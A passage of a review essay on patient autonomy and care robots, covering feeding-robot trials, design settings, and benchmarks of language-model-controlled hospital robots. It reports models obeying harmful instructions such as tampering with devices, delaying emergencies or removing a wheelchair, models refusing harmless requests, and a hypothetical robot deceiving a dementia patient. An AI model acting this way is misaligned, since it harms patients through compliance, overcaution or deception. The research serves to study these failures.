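Zhong and Schmiedel also describe earlier research by Kim and colleagues on a camera that detects falls in the bathroom. Medical staff wanted to respect an older person's request to stop filming, while caregivers considered observation part of their duty. The findings led to software that analyses a person's joint movements and does not store the camera images. For the resident with dementia, whose bathroom privacy counted for little in the Dutch formula, such software is a better solution than adjusting the formula's weights.

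### Yogurt in a Barcelona hospital

Vallès-Peris, Barrué and Alenyà (2026) studied a feeding robot called Nyam in a Barcelona hospital for geriatric and palliative care. Nine patients aged 52 to 86, all with severe upper-body mobility problems, each ate an afternoon snack with the robot's help on five days, for a total of 45 meals. The hospital excluded patients with dementia. A researcher observed one of each patient's last two meals and interviewed the patient.

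Three patients used each version of the robot. The first version moved when the patient pressed a button. The second responded when the patient looked at it or opened their mouth, and the third also spoke. The researchers had expected to learn how the robot's independence affected the patient's independence, but they noticed no difference between the versions. With so few patients, only a very large difference would have stood out.

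The patients had little choice. The first patients could eat only skimmed yogurt, because custard fell off the spoon. Setting up the robot took about 20 minutes and sometimes 45, and on one day seven visitors crowded into a shared room where the other patient was in pain. The robot then needed at least ten minutes to serve half to three quarters of a yogurt. Yet the patients were cheerful and said the robot was good for their autonomy and well-being.

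Vallès-Peris and colleagues explain this through relational autonomy. These patients already depended on nurses, relatives, adjustable beds and call buttons for almost everything they did, so they needed this whole network to work. The robot brought new people into it. Grandchildren who didn't usually come visited, relatives made video calls to see the robot, and a hospital director greeted a patient who usually spent the day alone. The researchers call the robot's capacity to connect with other people and things its "heteronomy", and consider it more important for the patient than how independently the robot works.

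This challenges any model that calculates autonomy from a patient's own abilities and freedom from interference. In the six-part Dutch model, the crowd at the bedside would count only as a loss. Suppose a patient starts with full negative autonomy and the crowd lowers her privacy from 1 to 0.4. With equal weights, privacy makes up a third of negative autonomy, so negative autonomy falls from 1 to 0.8. The model multiplies this by her positive autonomy, so her overall score falls by a fifth, but the patients reported the opposite. Either the formula leaves out something important, or the patients were describing the pleasure of company, not their autonomy.

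The interviews give the second explanation some support. An 86-year-old woman said she didn't like the robot but also said it was good. When asked whether she wanted to keep eating with it, she answered, "Yes, with many people." An 83-year-old man was pleased that the hospital counted on him for such things. The researchers acknowledge the Hawthorne effect, in which people often respond well to the attention they receive in a study, but they think the relationships behind that effect deserve study themselves.

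That is reasonable, but the attention came from the trial, in which a roboticist and a nursing assistant attended every meal. If a hospital later bought the robot so that one assistant could serve six patients, each patient could have less company than before. Researchers would need to observe the robot in ordinary use, without visitors, to find out which effects last.

The relational account is more useful to whoever decides how to introduce the robot than to the robot itself. It isn't meant as a formula, and it doesn't tell a robot what to do when a patient refuses a spoonful. *A Community-Centered Design Framework for Robot-Assisted Feeding Systems* (Bhattacharjee, 2019) reaches a similar view from engineering and treats feeding as a service that involves a whole community. *Reconceptualizing Autonomy in Elderly Care in the Robot Era* (Li, 2022) adds that robots affect caregivers' autonomy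 too. One caregiver in Suzhou told Li that a toileting robot made users lie still in one position and rubbed their skin. The staff ended up doing the job themselves.

### How much control people want over the spoon

Patients who value company at meals may still want to decide when a robot feeds them. In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020) had ten people with mobility impairments compare robots that gave them different amounts of control. The least independent version asked the user how to pick up each piece of fruit, how to bring it to the mouth and when. Other versions made one of these choices for the user. Participants had no clear preference for the extra automation, although it saved them effort. They preferred voice commands when eating alone, but a web page became more popular when they had company.

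Other studies also found that people want more than reduced effort. In *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application* (2024), people with limited arm mobility rated how much automation they wanted from 0 to 10. The most common answer was 5, and nobody chose the highest levels. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) reports that full automation took less effort than manual control but had a lower average satisfaction score.

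People can also feel in control without giving orders. In *Control Without Control*, Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues (2026) analysed comments on two feeding robots that respond to natural cues. One robot uses glasses worn by the user to detect chewing, speech and head movements, and waits until the user seems ready for the next bite. One of the two participants with impairments said, "I'm in control of the meal." But when the robot failed to notice that somebody was still chewing, that person had to keep watching it. Only two of the 43 people in the two studies had motor impairments, and a misread cue matters more for someone who cannot easily turn away.

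The strongest example of user control is the feeding robot that Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues describe in *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*. They designed it with two people who had quadriplegia, one of whom had long let only his mother feed him. With a robot, he said, "it would be me feeding me". Users choose each bite on a screen and can pause the robot, send it back or redirect it at any time. Six people ate meals of their choice with it in a cafeteria, an office or a conference room, and one of the co-designers used it at home for ten meals over five days. Most users rated it above caregivers for independence and control.

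These users depended on a machine for every mouthful, and it gave them more control over their meals. Like Sally with her cup of tea in Formosa's example, they gained this control from a new option, which the six-part model doesn't include.

### Measuring felt autonomy

If robots affect how autonomous people feel, researchers need a way to measure that effect. Glawe, Schmeckel and colleagues (2026) at RWTH Aachen University searched five databases and found only 22 suitable studies, published between 2011 and early 2024.

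Most of the studies used one of two methods. Psychologists who regard autonomy as a basic need used questionnaires that ask, for example, whether people feel free to be themselves. Researchers interested in the "sense of agency", the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects, often measured it indirectly. In a typical test, a participant presses a key, hears a tone a moment later and estimates the time between the two. People tend to perceive this time as shorter when they acted voluntarily, so a shorter estimate suggests a stronger sense of agency. No study in the review examined how the two measures relate.

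Glawe and colleagues sorted the possible influences into five groups: contact with robots, how the robot communicates, how it adapts to the user, how much it resembles a human, and how users differ. None had a consistent effect, but several individual results are useful for care. In an educational game for children with diabetes, a robot that offered choices, acknowledged the child's mood and used personally relevant situations increased the children's sense of autonomy. In another study, offering choices alone made no difference. Workers reported more autonomy when a robot helped as needed than when it helped constantly or not at all. When a delivery robot showed pedestrians the path it expected them to take, they felt less in control, although nobody had told them to follow it.

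Most of the experiments were short laboratory tasks. They cannot detect the slow loss of confidence that worries Formosa.

A high score for felt autonomy also wouldn't prove that a robot respects its user. If the wrong-button trick works, Frank will feel that he discovered the forum himself. A woman who doesn't know that her robot reports to her daughter may feel perfectly free. Questionnaires can reveal pressure that designers have overlooked, but not tricks or reporting that the user doesn't know about.

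### What a designer could take from this

Designers could start with settings like those in the table and let each user change them. No single study tested this combination.

| Situation | Starting setting | What the user can change | What must stay open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | One reminder, and an explanation if she wants it | Timing, number of reminders, who learns of a refusal | Refusing the tablet |
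| Fall | Call for help after a short delay, or at once if there is no answer | The delay, within limits, and whom the robot calls | Trying to get up alone |
| Exercise or therapy | Invite her, ask why she refuses, address that reason | Times and activities | Declining without losing unrelated help |
| Feeding | Wait for a clear sign before each bite | Speed, distance, type of command | Stopping the spoon at any moment |

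Changing a setting should take little effort, since many users have limited strength or movement. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which people with paralysis tried different ways to set a robot's speed, its distance from them and how often it notifies them. One way was to describe their preferences in ordinary language.

Somebody must also decide who may change the robot's settings. One Dutch participant said that Frank's daughter should not program his robot against his wishes, even if he might come to enjoy the forum. A British participant wanted Nina to tell the programmers what the robot should say. A workable rule would let relatives and nurses propose changes that take effect only when the user accepts them. Knowing the password would not give a relative authority to make changes. The robot should be able to tell the user who proposed each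 change. If the user lacks the capacity to decide about a particular setting, a surrogate could decide that one and leave the others to the user.

The fall alarm is the only robot response in the table that the user can't switch off completely. Most participants in the focus groups wanted that limit, but the provider should explain it before the robot arrives, while Louis can still choose a simpler device or none. The stop command for feeding needs no such limit, because a mistaken stop delays the next spoonful by a few seconds, whereas a robot that ignores a real command pushes food towards somebody who may be choking.

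## Hospital robots controlled by language models

A setting such as "one reminder" protects a patient only if the robot applies it every time. In some newer designs, a language model chooses the robot's actions based on instructions in ordinary language, and nobody writes rules for each situation. The model has no score for autonomy or weight for harm that an engineer could look up. How it weighs a patient's refusal against her health depends mostly on its training, so researchers have to infer this from its behavior in tests.

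### How an instruction becomes an action

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 72 language models as the controller of a simulated hospital robot. Before the robot starts work, the model receives descriptions of its role and the room, and a list of 11 skills. The skills include driving to a place, picking up an object, summarising a patient's information, changing or deleting data, switching a machine on or off, and doing nothing. The room contains three patients, a nurse, a visitor and equipment such as a life-support machine.

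Someone then gives the robot an instruction. The model either refuses or replies with one skill and the details needed to use it, such as which object to pick up. Once the simulation confirms that the robot has used the skill, the model can choose the next action.

Suppose a nurse tells the robot to bring water to patient B, who has asked for some. The only full cup in the room is beside patient A, who is frail and elderly. The robot would have to take patient A's water, and none of its 11 skills is for asking permission. If the model sends the robot for that cup, it puts patient B's request above patient A's claim to the water, even though the system assigns no number to either.

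The room description also leaves out what the patients have agreed to or refused. MedEthEx at least had a doctor judge whether a refusal was fully autonomous. Here the model would have to detect a refusal in what somebody says and decide on its own how much weight to give it.

### How often the models obeyed harmful instructions

Nakao and Takemoto used GPT-4.1 to write most of their 270 harmful instructions, 30 in each of nine categories. The categories include delaying an emergency response, tampering with medical devices, stealing supplies, violating a patient's privacy, and inappropriate physical contact or abuse. GPT-4.1 refused to write instructions for three categories, including physical contact, so they used the smaller GPT-4.1 mini for those. They then used GPT-5 to check all 270 against the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics, and it classified each one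 as breaking at least one principle.

GPT-5.4 judged the models' responses by the same principles, and any breach counted as a violation. The models' violation rates averaged 54.4% and ranged from 6.3% (17 of the 270 instructions) to 98.1%.

The median rate of obeying harmful instructions was 23.7% for proprietary models, which companies run on their own computers, and 72.8% for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Privacy rules often make it hard for hospitals to send patients' data to an outside company, so the open-weight models are often easier for them to use, even though they obey harmful instructions more often.

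Newer and larger models had lower violation rates. Among 45 open-weight models, being one standard deviation newer was associated with a rate about 13 percentage points lower, and being one standard deviation larger (on a logarithmic scale) with a rate about 10 points lower. Further training on medical material did not reliably help. The medical model had a lower rate than its general-purpose counterpart in only seven of 14 pairs.

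A robot that refused everything would have a perfect score on this test, so Nakao and Takemoto had GPT-5.4 rewrite each instruction as a similar but harmless one. On average, the models refused 11.9% of these. Across all 72 models, those with fewer violations did not refuse more harmless instructions, but within the Claude and Gemini families, models with fewer violations did refuse more. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of the harmless instructions. A robot controlled by such a model would also limit the autonomy of a patient who depended on it for a drink or a book.

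The paper charts the rates for each category but doesn't give exact figures for privacy violations or physical contact, the two categories closest to negative autonomy. It reports that Meta's Llama models did especially badly on privacy and that the Claude models had low rates in all nine categories. In most model families, delayed emergencies and device tampering produced more violations than theft or destruction.

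Nakao and Takemoto suggest that these instructions look more like ordinary clinical orders. One example is an order to immediately increase the oxygen from a patient's life-support machine. A doctor, unlike a visitor, might have good reason to say that. The test doesn't identify the speaker, so the model cannot check whether that person has the authority to give the order.

In all nine categories, the harmful idea comes from the person directing the robot, and none covers a patient who refuses something that staff have properly ordered. If a nurse sends the robot to patient A with a tablet and patient A says no, the nurse's instruction is still harmless. A model could refuse all 270 harmful instructions and still keep bringing the tablet back. The grading of the harmless instructions could even make a robot less likely to check first, because it penalizes responses that ask for unnecessary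 human confirmation. The medical association's principles don't directly address patient refusal either. The one about freedom of choice protects the physician's freedom to choose whom to treat.

### Taking away a mobility aid

In an earlier study, *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) described a robot with arms and a vision system to four chatbots and asked them to rate a list of tasks, including one whose harm depends on what the patient wants. The chatbots were the December 2023 versions of Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot (running GPT-4), ChatGPT (running GPT-3.5) and HuggingChat (running Llama 2). These versions are now three years old and far behind current models.

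Taking a mobility aid, such as a wheelchair, away from its user was the only harmful task that all four chatbots rated "acceptable". It was Copilot's only such mistake, while Gemini made three, ChatGPT eight and HuggingChat ten. Each chatbot rated the tasks only once in each version of the test, so the exact counts mean little.

Whether moving a wheelchair is harmful depends on permission. A carer might move it to the corner every night because its owner has asked for more space by the bed. If the carer moves it there at noon without asking, the owner cannot go anywhere, and under the Mental Capacity Act this would probably count as restraint. The instruction in the test did not mention permission, and Azeem and colleagues argue that in such cases a robot should ask the owner before doing anything.

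The chatbots also recognised the name of a harm more reliably than a description of it. All four rejected "sexual predation", but ChatGPT and HuggingChat accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes. This matters in care because a relative who wants to stop a man from leaving the house may ask the robot to put his walking frame away without calling it restraint.

Asking the models whether each task was acceptable seems to have made their ratings more accurate. About a fifth of the ratings were wrong when the researchers asked only how difficult each task was, compared with about an eighth when they also asked about acceptability. A designer could make a model judge acceptability as a separate step before the robot moves, although one run with old models is weak evidence that this would work well.

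### Estimating a model's weights from its choices

Resolving hard medical dilemmas requires a fine balance between principles, unlike refusing to push a patient out of bed. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) used 50 such dilemmas to estimate how much weight 12 language models and 25 American physicians give to each of the four principles. One dilemma is whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily or discharge them.

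Every case offers two medically reasonable recommendations. For each recommendation, the researchers recorded whether it promotes a principle (+1), violates it (−1) or does neither (0). They subtracted the second recommendation's values from the first's and looked for the weights that best predicted the choices:

log-odds of choosing the first recommendation = sum over the four principles of (weight × difference)

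Pontier and Hoorn chose the weights in their formula and used them to calculate decisions. Chandak and colleagues did nearly the reverse, calculating the weights from observed decisions, and then converted each set of weights into shares that add up to 100%.

The table shows some of the results. The last column applies the formula to the simplest conflict, where one recommendation promotes autonomy and violates beneficence, the second does the reverse, and neither involves the other two principles.

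| Who decides | Autonomy | Beneficence | Non-maleficence | Justice | Chance of choosing autonomy over beneficence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 physicians together | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 11.1% | 48% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 28.6% | 15.8% | 11.1% | 44.5% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5% | 21.8% | 52.6% | 5.1% | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% | 22% |
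| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.0% | 68.7% | 13.3% | 5.9% | 29% |

All the models gave autonomy a smaller share than the physicians did as a group. But the shares exaggerate the differences, because converting weights to shares stretches small gaps. GPT-5.2's share for beneficence is 11 times its share for autonomy. Undoing the conversion gives a gap of 0.262 × ln(67.6 / 6.1), or about 0.63, between the two weights. In the plainest conflict this gap counts twice, which gives log-odds of 1.26 and a 78% chance of choosing beneficence. GPT-5.2 clearly prefers beneficence, but it would still choose autonomy in about one such case in five.

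The physicians also disagreed widely, with individual shares for autonomy ranging from 16.7% to 81.3%. Eight of the 12 models were at least as close to the group's profile as most individual physicians were. A patient who dislikes one doctor's priorities can sometimes ask for another doctor, but if every robot in a hospital runs the same model, every patient gets the same priorities.

The estimates depend on how people label the cases. When eight physicians relabelled them, the principle with the largest share stayed the same for only six of the 12 models. The selection of cases also limits what the results show about refusals. Physicians reviewing the draft cases rejected some because the patient's decision-making capacity already determined the answer. Reasonable doctors might disagree about the remaining cases, so a low share for autonomy does not show that GPT-5.2 would overrule a woman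 with capacity who declines a tablet.

### Steady answers, but not the same ones

Chandak and colleagues put every case to each model ten times, and a typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times in 82% of the cases. The physicians were far more divided, and in 24 of the 50 cases neither recommendation received more than 70% of their votes. A model's consistency is therefore weak evidence that its answer is the only reasonable one, and a nurse could not tell how doubtful a case was by asking the robot twice.

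Rewording made little difference either. The researchers tested three models on versions of the cases that changed some or all of the words in the ethically important phrases but kept the meaning. The models departed from their usual answer less than 9% of the time, compared with 3% when they were given the original text again. When the researchers reversed the meaning, for example by making the patient prefer the other treatment, the models departed from their usual answer 23% of the time. The patient's wishes therefore affected the recommendations, but reversing those wishes usually didn't change them.

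Language models often disagree about medical ethics. Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, asked five models for a yes or no on 60 short dilemmas. Pairs of models agreed 79% of the time. Llama-3-8B endorsed the proposed action in 16.7% of its answers, while the other four endorsed it in 39% to 44%. The researchers set no correct answers, so the figures show only how much a recommendation depends on which model a hospital uses.

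The studies also disagree about whether language models favour autonomy over beneficence. In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 208 cases about rare diseases and made them answer with a single letter. When the two principles conflicted directly, the models generally chose autonomy. *PrinciplismQA* (2025), which also tests language models on medical ethics, likewise reports that most of them do best on autonomy and justice and worst on beneficence.

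GPT-5.2's preference for beneficence seems to contradict this, but the tests differed. Chandak and colleagues told the models to answer as an experienced physician advising a patient, while Zhao and colleagues gave them no role. The two studies also used different cases and mostly different models. A language model may not give autonomy the same weight in every test, unlike Pontier and Hoorn's program, which gives it a fixed weight of 1.

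Zhao and colleagues found that the GPT models' odds of choosing autonomy were 5.7 times higher when a case named an individual as the decision-maker than when it named a committee. They call this an authority bias. But they did not test the same case with only the decision-maker changed. Almost all the cases involving justice had a committee, and the models favoured justice over every other principle. The models may have chosen autonomy less often in committee cases because it was competing with justice, not because the case named a committee.

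The experiment would be easy to run properly for a care robot. Researchers could give a model the same refusal twice, changing only whether the instructions describe a robot that works for the patient or for the hospital.

### Improving the answers with instructions

*Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* (Mugu, Carr and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to addressing refusal. Its 44 cases about patient autonomy include seven on refusing treatment. In one, a fully oriented 79-year-old man with chest pain refuses help from an ambulance crew. Three older models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5) initially matched the majority of a five-physician panel in 22 to 27 of the 44 cases, hardly better than chance.

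Mugu and colleagues then improved their instructions until the models matched the panel in 38 to 40 of the 44 cases. This is less impressive than it sounds, partly because they had used the same cases to develop the instructions. In one case, a teacher has brought a nine-year-old girl to hospital for surgery that is not urgent. Gemini first said that the surgeon could proceed, but it said no when the question was changed to ask whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority". The new question mentioned the issue that Gemini had missed, and a robot will not get that help when, for example, a patient pushes a spoon away.

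A hospital could instead give the model a general policy. *MedConstBench* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-weight models with three such policies and with no policy. Nine other models scored each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it respected each of four principles, including autonomy. On 400 clinical dilemmas, a policy based on World Health Organization guidance for AI in health raised the autonomy scores of nine of the ten models. For example, Xiaomi's MiMo-7B rose from 1.41 to 1.70. The exception was Llama-3-8B, which fell from 1.52 to 1.26 and also scored lower on the other three principles.

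By contrast, a short policy built around "first, do no harm" lowered the autonomy scores of eight models and raised that of only one. A hospital that added such a policy to make its robot safer might make it more paternalistic without noticing, especially if the hospital measured only harm. However, these scores reflect what the models wrote, and a robot can write respectfully about a patient's refusal and then act against it.

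A general reminder did little to reduce violations when the output was an action. When Nakao and Takemoto told the 17 models with the highest violation rates to be responsible and avoid harmful content, the average rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. With the reminder, one small medical model went from refusing 7% of harmless instructions to refusing 96%.

No published test of hospital robots seems to include a model released after April 2026. The newest model in the studies of clinical dilemmas is GPT-5.6 Sol, which Chandak and colleagues tested in July 2026. The trend in Nakao and Takemoto's results suggests that later models would obey fewer harmful instructions, but their test did not cover how models treat a patient's refusal.

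### Learned weights and written ones

A language model is much better than the older programs at finding out what a patient means by refusing. If the woman with high blood pressure refuses her tablet, the robot can ask why, answer her questions and, if she agrees, give her nurse the reason in a sentence. It can also handle situations that nobody listed in advance, such as a patient wanting to take the tablet after her daughter has left.

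A language model can also justify its recommendation. In the study by Chandak and colleagues, the models' explanations mentioned on average 86% of the principles at stake, counting both sides equally. Such explanations help a nurse who has to check the recommendation. But an explanation can discuss autonomy at length even if autonomy had little influence on the decision.

The older programs are easier to change when somebody disagrees with them. An engineer can read Pontier and Hoorn's three weights, change one and recalculate all six cases in a few minutes. The weights that Chandak and colleagues estimated only summarize past choices, so nobody can edit GPT-5.2's weight for autonomy from 6.1% to 40%. The summary can also go out of date when the company releases a new version. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the usual recommendation changed in six of the 50 cases, so a hospital would have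 to repeat its tests after every update.

Like METHAD, a language model cannot guarantee that a competent refusal will stand. Even a very low error rate would add up. If the robots in a large hospital met 20 competent refusals a day and wrongly overrode one in a hundred, they would override 73 patients a year. (These numbers are invented.)

Designers can combine the two approaches by building firm limits into the robot's list of skills. A robot with no skill for switching off machines cannot switch off a life-support machine, whatever anyone persuades the model to attempt. For actions that the robot does need, a short conventional program could check the model's commands before they reach the motors. After a patient refuses her tablet, for example, this program would block another offer until she asks for it or until the time she has agreed to. Nakao and Takemoto also caution against relying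 on the model's own refusals, because earlier research suggests that language models refuse harmful requests less reliably when they must answer in the structured format that robots use.

A language model could talk with the patient and report whether she has refused, while a fixed program decides what the robot may do next. The model might still mistake "not now, dear" for a yes. But researchers could measure how often it makes such errors by testing it on recordings of real conversations, and people are more likely to agree on whether a patient said no than on how much her refusal should weigh against her health.

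## A robot that follows its patient's own values, and the case against moral machines

In *Machine Ethics in Care*, the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn (2024) proposes a "moral avatar", a home care robot that applies its user's own moral outlook whenever it has to choose. The programmed limits on what the robot may do would then come from the patient, rather than from ethicists, as in the Andersons' work, or from the public, as in the Annie survey.

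She begins by doubting experts. She agrees with John Rawls that careful, rational people will still disagree about ethics, because the evidence is complex, moral concepts are vague and people's experience affects how they weigh values. She concludes that people have a right to make their own moral decisions, and that this right matters most when a decision mainly affects the person who needs care. Ethicists who set a robot's values without involving patients would therefore be paternalistic. The Andersons have since tried adding public opinion, but she thinks this only combines the experts' paternalism with the majority's.

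### How the avatar would learn

The avatar starts from a fixed list of values, which Misselhorn takes from the capability approach of Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen. This approach sets out what people need to flourish and are morally entitled to have. The list includes life, bodily health and integrity, the use of one's mind and senses, and the chance to form one's own idea of a good life. Designers would then interview people who need care to find out what these values mean to them in old age.

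Next, the robot would present each user with everyday scenarios in which the values conflict. It might ask how insistently it should intervene if she hasn't moved for a while, or whether it should monitor her health constantly and report to a hospital. From her choices, it would infer which values matter most to her, apply this profile to new situations and keep refining it. Misselhorn prefers scenarios to observation because a robot that learned by watching might violate a user's privacy before learning how much privacy matters to her.

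Suppose the woman with high blood pressure chooses privacy over health in eight of ten scenarios, and her neighbour does the reverse. If they each forget a pill, her robot reminds her once and tells nobody, while his reminds him twice and then messages his daughter. This approach has an advantage over a list of settings because neither of them had to foresee the situation.

Misselhorn understands personal autonomy as the capacity to determine one's life by one's most cherished moral values. By that standard, an avatar might protect autonomy better than relatives or caregivers, who may be tempted to impose their own views. A Kantian might object that people give up part of their moral autonomy when they delegate moral decisions to a machine. Misselhorn replies that the avatar decides only where its user could not have decided herself, and that working through the scenarios exercises her moral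 judgement. A remote-controlled robot would leave every choice to the user, but it could not remind her of something she had forgotten.

She sets several limits. The user must be able to override the robot at any point. The robot must check its own functioning, switch itself off if it becomes unsafe, and ignore some preferences, such as a wish to insult or injure other people. It suits only people who are physically frail but not cognitively impaired. Nobody should be forced to use one, and it must not leave its user isolated. The article reports no trial with users.

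### When a user's values change or conflict

A profile can go out of date. Suppose a man chose privacy over safety in 18 of 20 scenarios, but after a bad fall he wants the robot to check on him. If the robot gives every answer equal weight, he has to correct it 17 times before safety outnumbers privacy. If it uses only his last ten answers, and all of those favoured privacy, six corrections are enough, but then one anxious week could also override a lifelong preference. It is better to treat an explicit instruction as a decision, so that when he says "check on me every night", the robot does so from that night on, whatever the profile predicts.

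The robot's task is harder when the user's values conflict. The woman may rank health first because she wants to see her grandchildren grow up, and still refuse a tablet that makes her dizzy. Her robot could mention what she said about her grandchildren, which might help her reflect. But if it counted her profile against her refusal, it would be putting a supposed "real" self above her stated wishes, which Isaiah Berlin warned against. Misselhorn's override prevents this if a refusal counts as an override. The profile then guides the robot only where the user has not said what she wants.

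The override protects the patient least when the avatar has the most power. A woman lying unconscious on the floor can't correct her robot's prediction of whom she would want it to call. For a few serious situations like this, explicit instructions she gave in advance would be safer than an inference from scenarios about other situations.

A man who buys the robot at 75 may develop dementia by 85. If the robot keeps learning, it will treat the effects of his illness as new values, but if it freezes his profile, it will hold him to views he may no longer hold. Excluding people who already have cognitive impairment when they buy the robot does not solve this problem, so somebody would have to reassess the arrangement as he changed.

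### A request for help with self-harm

Suppose a user who values independence most asks the robot to bring him something he intends to hurt himself with. Misselhorn's article does not discuss this case, and her proposal could support either bringing the object or refusing. Life and bodily health are on the fixed list of values, but the user determines how much they count and can override the robot's decisions.

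The design needs to distinguish between a patient stopping the robot and a patient commanding it to do something. As with euthanasia, a right to refuse something does not include a right to somebody else's help. The robot can therefore decline a command, whatever the patient's profile contains, without overriding a refusal.

The robot would then have detected that he is in danger, and calling somebody against his wishes would override him. Soft paternalism supports the call, because a wish to hurt oneself often arises in a passing crisis, and a person who comes can talk to him and find out whether his did. As with the fall alarm, the provider should explain this limit before he accepts the robot. The limit should also be narrow, because a man who cannot walk to the kitchen needs the robot for things that other adults do without asking anyone. If it refused his every unhealthy request, he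 would have less freedom than his neighbours.

### Seven reasons for building moral machines

Some philosophers think nobody should build robots to make such judgements. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins's *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018) examines seven common arguments for robots that reason morally about more than safety, without a person's input at the time. Machine ethicists soon responded. Anderson, Neely and colleagues (2019) distinguish "implicitly" ethical machines, designed to avoid unethical consequences, from "explicitly" ethical ones, designed to behave ethically. The critique concerns the explicit kind. Formosa and Ryan's *Making Moral Machines* answers the objections to all seven arguments.

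Two of the arguments for moral machines are that robots will inevitably enter morally charged places, such as hospitals, and that they are becoming too complex for engineers to predict. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that a machine can work in such a place without having a moral role, as a therapy dog does. Corti, for example, is a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack but leaves the decision to the operator. Designers can also restrict where an unpredictable machine operates. Nobody knows which move the program AlphaGo will make next, but it can only play Go. Formosa and Ryan's main counterexample is the self-driving car, which may have to choose whom to hit before any human could react. On these two points, the critics have the better argument about care, because care robots rarely face choices like that. When a patient refuses a tablet, there is usually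 time to reach a nurse, and designers can limit what a robot is able to do in a home even if they cannot control what happens there.

A stronger argument from machine ethicists is that robots need moral reasoning to avoid injuring people. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that engineers should make robots safe without it, just as lift doors use sensors to avoid hurting people. Formosa and Ryan reply that a robot designed only for safety might try to make a patient take her medicine every time. They think a robot may need moral reasoning when inaction would allow harm, when protecting one person would endanger another, or when safety conflicts with another value such as autonomy. This applies only if leaving the decision to a human is impossible, too slow or otherwise unsuitable.

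Formosa and Ryan compare a robot that enforces medication with one that weighs autonomy against harm. The comparison shows that safety is not enough for a care robot, but it doesn't show that the robot must do the weighing, because it leaves out a robot that explains the tablet once and then accepts the patient's answer. The designers of that robot have already considered autonomy, so the robot doesn't need to weigh it. Formosa and Ryan's own example of a moral machine, EthEl, does not consider why a patient refuses.

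Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also doubt that moral reasoning would make robots more trustworthy. They argue that people feel betrayed by someone they trusted but only disappointed by a machine they relied on, and that it is inconsistent to call robots unpredictable while asking the public to trust them. Formosa and Ryan think moral reasoning could make robots either more or less trustworthy. They mention a robot that would deserve less trust because its moral reasoning leads it to deceive a patient with dementia so that she takes her medicine.

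Another argument for moral robots is that they could prevent their own misuse. The critics ask whether a robot that fetches an elderly person's fourth glass of wine is being misused or doing its job. Formosa and Ryan answer that a relative would usually bring the wine, because adults may make unhealthy choices. They are right, but a robot that brought whatever its user asked for would bring it too. That rule would need exceptions, for example if the user had just taken a sedative, and with enough exceptions it would become hard to distinguish from moral reasoning.

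Some machine ethicists expect robots to be better moral reasoners than people because robots are impartial and never tire. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that this assumes that moral truths exist and can be known, that good judgement may require emotions, and that people who hand moral decisions to machines may lose the skill of making them. Formosa and Ryan answer that a self-driving car with time to consider the moral issues could do better than a driver acting on instinct, whether or not knowable moral truths exist. They take the loss of skill more seriously and see it as a reason for caution with care robots in particular. For example, a nurse who no longer has to ask patients why they refuse care will probably get worse at asking.

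The last argument for moral machines is that building them teaches people about ethics. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins doubt this, because human moral judgement depends on emotions and circumstances that ethical theories leave out. Formosa and Ryan point to the rule that MedEthEx derived, which the Andersons say nobody had stated before. Even if Formosa and Ryan are right, a laboratory program could teach the same lesson without involving a patient.

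Van Wynsberghe and Robbins call for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills. For care robots, the most useful part would be a ban on claiming that they have these skills, because a company that calls its robot "moral" invites a lonely patient to believe that it cares about her. A ban on the reasoning itself would be harder to define, since a robot that postpones a reminder because its patient has a visitor is already weighing the reminder against the visit.

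### Nobody can hold a machine responsible

Misselhorn agrees with the critics that such a robot cannot bear moral responsibility. This is the usual view, although *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* challenges it. Formosa and Ryan separate three worries: people may blame the robot when they should blame its maker, possibly nobody is fully to blame, and it is unclear how anyone could punish a robot.

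They see these as practical problems that rules can solve. Dog owners are responsible for their dogs even though they can't fully control them. For self-driving cars, the law could make manufacturers liable or require all users to pay into an insurance scheme. A patient who fell while trying to get past a robot in her doorway could receive compensation under similar rules.

But compensation comes after the event, and a patient needs somebody to be answerable before anyone overrides her. A nurse who keeps her in the room has to justify it, and the patient or her family can challenge those reasons, but they have nobody to challenge when a robot blocks the door by itself. The objection is therefore strong against robots that override patients and much weaker against reminders, where a named person can approve the schedule and answer for it.

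### A machine cannot understand what is at stake

*Moral zombies* rejects the functionalist view that a machine is a moral agent if it behaves like one, partly because engineers may never build a machine that fully matches human moral behaviour. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* argues that even a perfect match would not be enough. It draws on virtue ethics to argue that a good person perceives the reasons for an action and acts on them, which requires experience that an artificial agent lacks.

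A robot can respect a patient's refusal without understanding it. Suppose a patient refuses a tablet, and a robot stops offering it because it follows a rule, while a nurse stops because she understands what the decision means to the patient. The patient may prefer the nurse's company, but both the robot and the nurse have left the decision to the patient.

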